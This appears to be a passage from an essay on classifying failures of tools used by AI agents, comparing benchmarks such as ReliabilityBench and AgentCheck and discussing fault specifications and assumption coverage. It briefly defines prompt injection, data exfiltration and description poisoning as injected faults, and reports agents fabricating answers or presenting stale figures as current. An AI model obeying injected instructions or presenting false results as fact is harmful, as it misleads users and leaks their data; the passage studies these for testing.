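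Whether the YouTube results count as a failure depends on what the API is supposed to do. Suppose a researcher needs every video about a topic from a given month and gets two lists of equal length with a similarity of 0.3. Each list contains (1 + 0.3)/2, or 65%, of the videos that appear in at least one of them. If the API is supposed to return every match, both lists are badly incomplete. This would be an unsignaled content failure, since Efstratiou found no official documentation of the behavior. If the API is only supposed to suggest some relevant videos, both lists may be fine. The developers probably intended something closer to this, but many researchers have used the API as if it returned every match.

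Some uses require the answers to match even when each would be acceptable by itself. Grossman and colleagues give two reasons to want this from a search engine: people who ask the same question should get the same information, and a person should be able to find a source again. The first requires consistency across users, and the second requires it across one user's repeated calls. If a tool is meant to provide either kind of consistency, a difference between result lists can be a failure even when no item in them is wrong.

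Stable answers can also be bad. Goyal and colleagues derived each query from a real Reddit post, so they knew of at least one relevant post for every query. Reddit Answers listed that post for only 36% of the queries from large communities and 43% of those from small ones. Whether it listed the post for a given query rarely changed between runs (kappa of 0.87 and 0.85, respectively). Missing the post is not necessarily a failure, since others may answer the question just as well, but if it is, repeating the query would seldom reveal it.

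The same is true of a wrong answer that never varies. In one of Grossman and colleagues' examples, an AI Overview named the winner of a boxing match that had not happened yet. Of the sources it cited, only a post from a satirical sports account contained that claim.

An agent can often avoid these problems most easily by asking a question with only one correct answer. Efstratiou found that requests for particular YouTube items by their identifiers did not show the instability of YouTube's search. An agent can likewise search for the software project and then request the version number from the project's own record. That record may still come from a lagging replica or an old cache, so its "as of" time is worth checking.

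## Combining the dimensions and comparing published fault lists

The stale answers from the search API were an unsignaled, inconsistent content failure, one of eight combinations of domain, warning and consistency. To illustrate all eight, suppose it is −2 °C in Buffalo and the agents of two road crews, A and B, query the same weather server. Each needs a reading within ten seconds.

| | Consistent | Inconsistent |
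| --- | --- | --- |
| **Content, signaled** | Both receive "sensor offline". | A receives −2 °C, and B receives "sensor offline". |
| **Content, unsignaled** | Both receive 28 °C. | A receives −2 °C, and B receives 28 °C. |
| **Timing, signaled** | Both receive −2 °C after 40 seconds, marked "delayed". | A receives −2 °C after two seconds. B receives it after 40 seconds, marked "delayed". |
| **Timing, unsignaled** | Both receive −2 °C after 40 seconds, with no mark. | A receives −2 °C after two seconds. B receives it after 40 seconds, with no mark. |

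The table simplifies in two ways. It leaves out failures of both content and timing, which would need their own rows and bring the total to twelve cells. It also combines domain and warning, which describe what one user receives, with consistency, which compares what different users receive. If user A receives 28 °C without a warning and user B receives "sensor offline", the failure is inconsistent but signaled only for B. It is safer to record the domain and warning separately for each user and then compare the records.

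### Are the dimensions independent?

Since every cell has a possible example, no dimension fixes the value of another. Particular kinds of failure do rule out some cells, though.

A tool that has fallen silent can't signal its own failure, because sending a warning through the same interface would end the silence. If a second process inside the weather server notices the crash and replies "data unavailable", users receive a signaled content failure. A tool with frozen output can't signal its failure either, because its external state is constant and a warning would change it. For both kinds of halt, the warning has to come from somewhere else, such as a status page or the harness's timeout. Deliberately stopping the server for maintenance isn't a signaled failure, even if the operator announces it beforehand, because the 2004 taxonomy classifies it as a service shutdown rather than a failure.

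Early replies are also hard to signal, because a server sends one only when it hasn't checked whether the work is done. A booking server that checks and finds no booking yet can correctly reply "queued" instead of "booked".

Nobody seems to have measured how common each cell is. The MCP issue reports have no category for late replies that come with a warning. Such replies are probably rare, because a server that can't answer in time often returns an error instead. The reports also weren't sorted by whether other callers received the same result.

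Avižienis and colleagues similarly classified faults from eight viewpoints with two values each, which gives 256 combinations. They judged 31 of these likely. Many of the others make no sense. For example, a natural fault such as radiation has no intent. They published no such count for failures.

### Placing three fault lists in the table

Researchers who test agents usually write their own list of faults, and the lists are hard to compare by name. Three of them show why:

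- Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, tested agents on tasks such as booking flights. The benchmark lists eight faults, and its configuration files add two more.
- Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, present a tool that records an agent's run, then repeats it with one tool response changed. It has twelve faults with ten scenarios each.
- Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, tested a program that diagnoses failed tool calls and chooses a remedy. They injected seven faults that the program could detect and, in a separate experiment, wrong outputs without a warning.

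Each run has only one agent, so none of the three sends different answers to different callers. Consistency therefore doesn't apply, and only four classes remain. The table below classifies what the agent or its controlling program receives, assuming that the names of Gupta's data faults describe them accurately.

| Class | Gupta | Mazumder and Lia | Suresh Babu and Agrawal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
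| Content, signaled | Transient timeout, connection reset, soft rate limit | Timeout, API error, permission denied | Timeout, unavailable tool, malformed output, schema drift, partial response, stale context, contradictory evidence |
| Content, unsignaled | Partial response, schema drift, stale data, empty response | Schema drift, stale data, contradiction, wrong answer, silent empty result, false claim, prompt injection, data exfiltration | Wrong but plausible output |
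| Timing, signaled | – | – | – |
| Timing, unsignaled | High latency | – | – |
| Unclear or outside the table | Hard rate limit, cascading failure | Description poisoning | – |

(Prompt injection hides instructions in a tool's reply, and data exfiltration is a version that tells the agent to send user data to an attacker. Description poisoning puts the instructions in the tool's description, so it takes effect before any call.)

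The timing rows are almost empty because the "timeouts" are error messages. In Mazumder and Lia's worked example, the tool returns HTTP status 408, "Request Timeout", in place of its result. Gupta's pseudocode returns an error message without running the tool. These faults therefore can't reproduce the most dangerous consequence of a real timeout, which is a retry that repeats an action that has already taken effect. High latency appears only in Gupta's configuration for light faults, but the reported experiments used the medium one, which contains five of the ten named faults. So apparently none of the three studies reports how agents handle a correct answer that arrives late.

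Gupta's pseudocode also ties the warning to persistence. The agent receives an error message if a retry can succeed and an altered result if it can't. An experiment built this way can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of being able to retry. It also means that the hard rate limit, which represents a suspended account, produces an altered result, which is odd because a real API would normally report the suspension.

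### Causes, symptoms and signals

All three lists mix causes, signals and symptoms. "Schema drift" is a cause, a change to the tool's interface. "API error" is a signal. "Empty response" is a symptom, but not always of a failure, because Gupta gives its realistic source as "no results", which may be the right answer.

Failures with the same cause can belong to different classes. In Kraishan's experiment, schema drift caused a signaled failure, because the tool rejected a renamed parameter with an error message. In Mazumder and Lia's, the failure was unsignaled: a field in the result was renamed or missing, but the call appeared to succeed.

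Suresh Babu and Agrawal define their terms more carefully, separating the observable signal, the failure event and the inferred class, but their list of classes and remedies is less tidy. The class "verification or semantic failure" partly repeats one of its own signals, which is that a verifier has rejected the output. Two other classes, wrong tool selection and endless retrying, are agent mistakes rather than tool failures.

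A shared fault name can be misleading, as with stale data. Suresh Babu and Agrawal report that their system completed 100% of tasks with stale context, but the fault seems to have come with a signal in their benchmark. It interrupted a fixed workflow without recovery, which therefore completed none of the affected tasks, and turning off the verifier didn't change the overall success rate under the seven detectable faults.

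In AgentCheck, stale data arrives as an ordinary result, and the five agent configurations passed an average of 5 of the 10 scenarios. In one scenario, the agent was asked for India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, with the year in a separate field. Three configurations presented that figure as current, and the other two gave a 2024 estimate of about 1.43 billion.

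The separate experiment by Suresh Babu and Agrawal is closer to this case. Without a verifier, 13 to 18% of outputs were wrong and undetected, and adding one reduced this to zero. However, the verifier used each task's success criteria, so it had something close to an answer key, which real agents rarely have.

### Why a contradiction may not be an inconsistent failure

AgentCheck's "contradiction" fault sends one agent conflicting values from two tools. Despite its name, it is not an inconsistent failure, which requires one system with at least two users. Suppose one weather service correctly gives an agent −2 °C for Buffalo and another gives it 28 °C. The second service has an unsignaled content failure, and the contradiction is a symptom that helps the agent find it.

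The classification changes if both tools get their data from the same provider. The two tools are then the provider's users, and the provider has failed inconsistently if it sent them different readings for the same request. The agent can't tell from the two numbers whether this happened.

The tools may also disagree without either having failed. One could report the population of a city and the other that of its metropolitan area. AgentCheck passes an agent that acknowledges the conflict and doesn't simply pick a value, which is sensible in all these cases. The configurations did so in about half the scenarios.

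### Writing a fault specification

Most of this confusion would disappear if researchers described an injected fault by what it does. A specification needs to state how the value or delay changes, what warning comes with it, which callers it affects and how long it lasts. Here are two for the weather server:

| Field | Unit mix-up | Slow server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls | `get_weather_data`, any city | `get_weather_data`, any city |
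| Value | Replace the temperature *v* with 1.8*v* + 32, rounded | No change |
| Delay | None added | Add 30 seconds |
| Warning | None, and `isError` stays false | Add the text "delayed by 30 seconds" to the result |
| Callers | Agent A only | All agents |
| Duration | Every call until the run ends | Each agent's first call |
| Other evidence | A second tool returns a correct snow report | None |
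| Intended class | Content, unsignaled, inconsistent | Timing, signaled, consistent |

The unit mix-up turns −2 into 28 for A, while B still receives −2. The slow server produces a late reply only if the client's timeout is longer than the total wait.

The row for other evidence is based on *SSCBench* (2026), which examines what fault-injection tests measure. Two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome but leave the agent with different information. A later tool call may contradict the false value before or after the agent acts on it, or no call may contradict it at all. An agent that ignored a snow report made a different mistake from one that had nothing to compare with the false value.

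Existing formats cover parts of this. Iannillo and colleagues specify what changes, for how long and for which calls, and Gupta specifies a probability, an effect and whether a retry can succeed. Neither experiment needed the row on callers.

A specification also makes controlled comparisons easy, because a researcher can change one row and keep the rest. For example, adding the warning "sensor check failed" to the unit mix-up while still returning 28 would show the effect of the warning alone.

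The intended class still needs checking after each run, because an injected fault doesn't always cause a failure. Celsius and Fahrenheit agree at −40°, for example, so the unit mix-up would have no effect there. Kaynar and colleagues' fault for partial results was triggered in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for instance because the result had only one row.

Duration is also easy to get wrong. MCP-Injector's intermittent failures affected at most 10% of calls while they lasted, but the median run under faults made two tool calls. In 26 runs, the intermittent failure that MCP-Injector selected never occurred.

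### Assumption coverage

Whoever builds an agent has to assume something about how its tools fail. Powell calls the probability that such an assumption holds in reality its *assumption coverage*. If *X* is the assumption, then

Pr(system works) = Pr(system works, given *X*) × Pr(*X*) + *ε*,

where *ε* is the probability that *X* is false and the system works anyway. If *ε* is small, coverage sets a ceiling on dependability, however well the system handles the failures its designers expected. (A set of slides by Kopetz (2004) words it the other way round, as the probability that reality does not meet the assumptions, so it is worth checking which of the two a source means.)

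Suppose a harness handles every error message perfectly but trusts every other result. It relies on the assumption that all bad results come with a warning. Of the failures that Iannillo and colleagues mined from MCP projects, 12,481 were content failures with a clear persistence, and 9,841 of those were explicit errors. The assumption therefore covers

9,841 / 12,481 ≈ 79%

of them. If an agent meets five independent failures from this mix, the probability that at least one has no warning is

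1 − 0.788⁵ ≈ 70%.

Both numbers come from issue reports rather than failure rates in operation, so neither predicts what failures a deployed agent will encounter. The true coverage could be lower, because plausible wrong values often go unnoticed, or higher, because people seldom report brief errors.

Independence is also doubtful, because most of the reported failures are permanent. If all five failures come from one permanent fault that always behaves the same way, either all of them have a warning or none do. The probability of meeting a failure without a warning is then only 21%.

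Counting calls instead of faults can also change the coverage. In the MCP-Injector experiment, permanent incorrect output had a 12.5% chance of selection but made up 28.9% of the failures that agents received. Agents called tools more often when the results looked successful, which gave faults without a warning more opportunities to mislead them. They received an average of 7.5 failures per run with permanent incorrect output, compared with 4.2 with permanent explicit errors.

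A builder can raise coverage by having the harness also check each result against a correct schema. The builder then needs only the weaker assumption that every bad result has a warning or an invalid format. This covers 10,400 of the 12,481 failures, or 83%, and lowers the 70% to 60%. The gain is modest because most of the remaining failures look valid.

As Powell points out, weaker assumptions always have at least as much coverage but don't always make a system more dependable. They can require more components, which can fail too. To tolerate one failure, a system needs two units if failed units simply stop, but four if they may do anything. Let *q* be the probability that a unit fails during a job, and *p* the share of failures in which it simply stops. For small *q*, the two designs fail with probabilities of about

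*q*² + 2*q*(1 − *p*) for two units, and 6*q*² for four.

The two-unit design fails if both units fail or if either fails in any way other than a plain stop. The four-unit design fails if both units in any of its six pairs fail. If *q* is the probability that a unit fails during the job and *p* is the fraction of failures that are plain stops, the two designs are equally reliable when 1 − *p* = 2.5*q*. In Powell's example, a unit fails once in five years on average and the job takes ten hours, so *q* is about 0.00023. The two-unit design is then more reliable if more than about 99.94% of failures are plain stops.

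If *q* is 1%, the threshold drops to 97.5%. If an explicit error counts as a stop, the 79% from the issue reports would be well below that, so four tools would be better than two. But this holds only if the tools fail independently, and four search tools that share one database don't fail independently.

Kopetz recommends a separate "never-give-up" strategy for when the assumptions turn out to be false. The road crew could have a rule to salt the bridge whenever two sources disagree about frost, without first working out which one failed.

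### Is the scheme too coarse?

The three dimensions leave out how long a failure lasts, whether somebody caused it on purpose, and how much harm it does, which may be too much to omit. The 2004 taxonomy covers severity under its fourth viewpoint on failures, and duration and intent under faults. A classification that uses only the three dimensions has to be useful without this information.

The best argument for the dimensions is that they help predict which failures agents notice. Kraishan's agents noticed three quite different signaled faults about equally often, and wrong values much less often. AgentCheck's results mostly fit this pattern. The configurations it tested passed an average of 8.9 out of 10 scenarios for the three signaled faults, and 4.8 for stale, contradictory, irrelevant and empty results.

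There are exceptions. All five configurations passed every scenario in which a field was renamed or missing without warning. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, agents fabricated only 16% of answers after malformed results, less than half the rate for partial results and close to the 6 to 15% for faults with an error message. Powell's distinction between recognizably invalid and plausible values would help here, since malformed output is often easy to recognize.

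Gupta's results don't show the expected gap. Agents completed 79 of 80 runs with timeouts, 75 with rate limits and 78 with partial responses, so they failed most often with rate limits, a signaled fault. The counts differ by at most four runs, so this is weak evidence either way.

Even where the prediction works, it depends only on the warning. These experiments can't show whether domain or consistency helps predict whether a failure is noticed, because they include almost no late answers and no second caller. Domain and consistency are still useful for choosing a check, such as a timeout or a comparison between callers.

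Persistence matters more for what the agent should do next. The weakest model in AgentCheck passed 11 of 30 scenarios with timeouts, API errors and denied permissions, and all 30 when automatic retries were enabled. Retrying worked because AgentCheck changes only one response, so even a denied permission disappears on the second attempt, which a real one usually wouldn't. Stale, contradictory or irrelevant results produced no error to trigger a retry, and the model passed 12 of those 30 scenarios with retries enabled and 13 without.

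An attacker can choose which calls to corrupt, so when several malicious failures occur together, their probabilities shouldn't be multiplied as if the failures were independent. AgentCheck's agents passed 9.2 out of 10 of its security faults on average, but they could usually pass by not obeying an instruction, whether or not they had noticed it.

Severity is the easiest to leave out of a description of the tool, since it depends on the caller.

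Adding three levels of persistence and a yes-or-no entry for malice would turn the eight cells into 48, and it is already hard to fill fewer cells than that with experiments. Nearly all of MCP-Injector's failures, for example, were permanent. It seems reasonable to keep the eight cells for describing failures and to add persistence when specifying a fault or deciding whether to retry.
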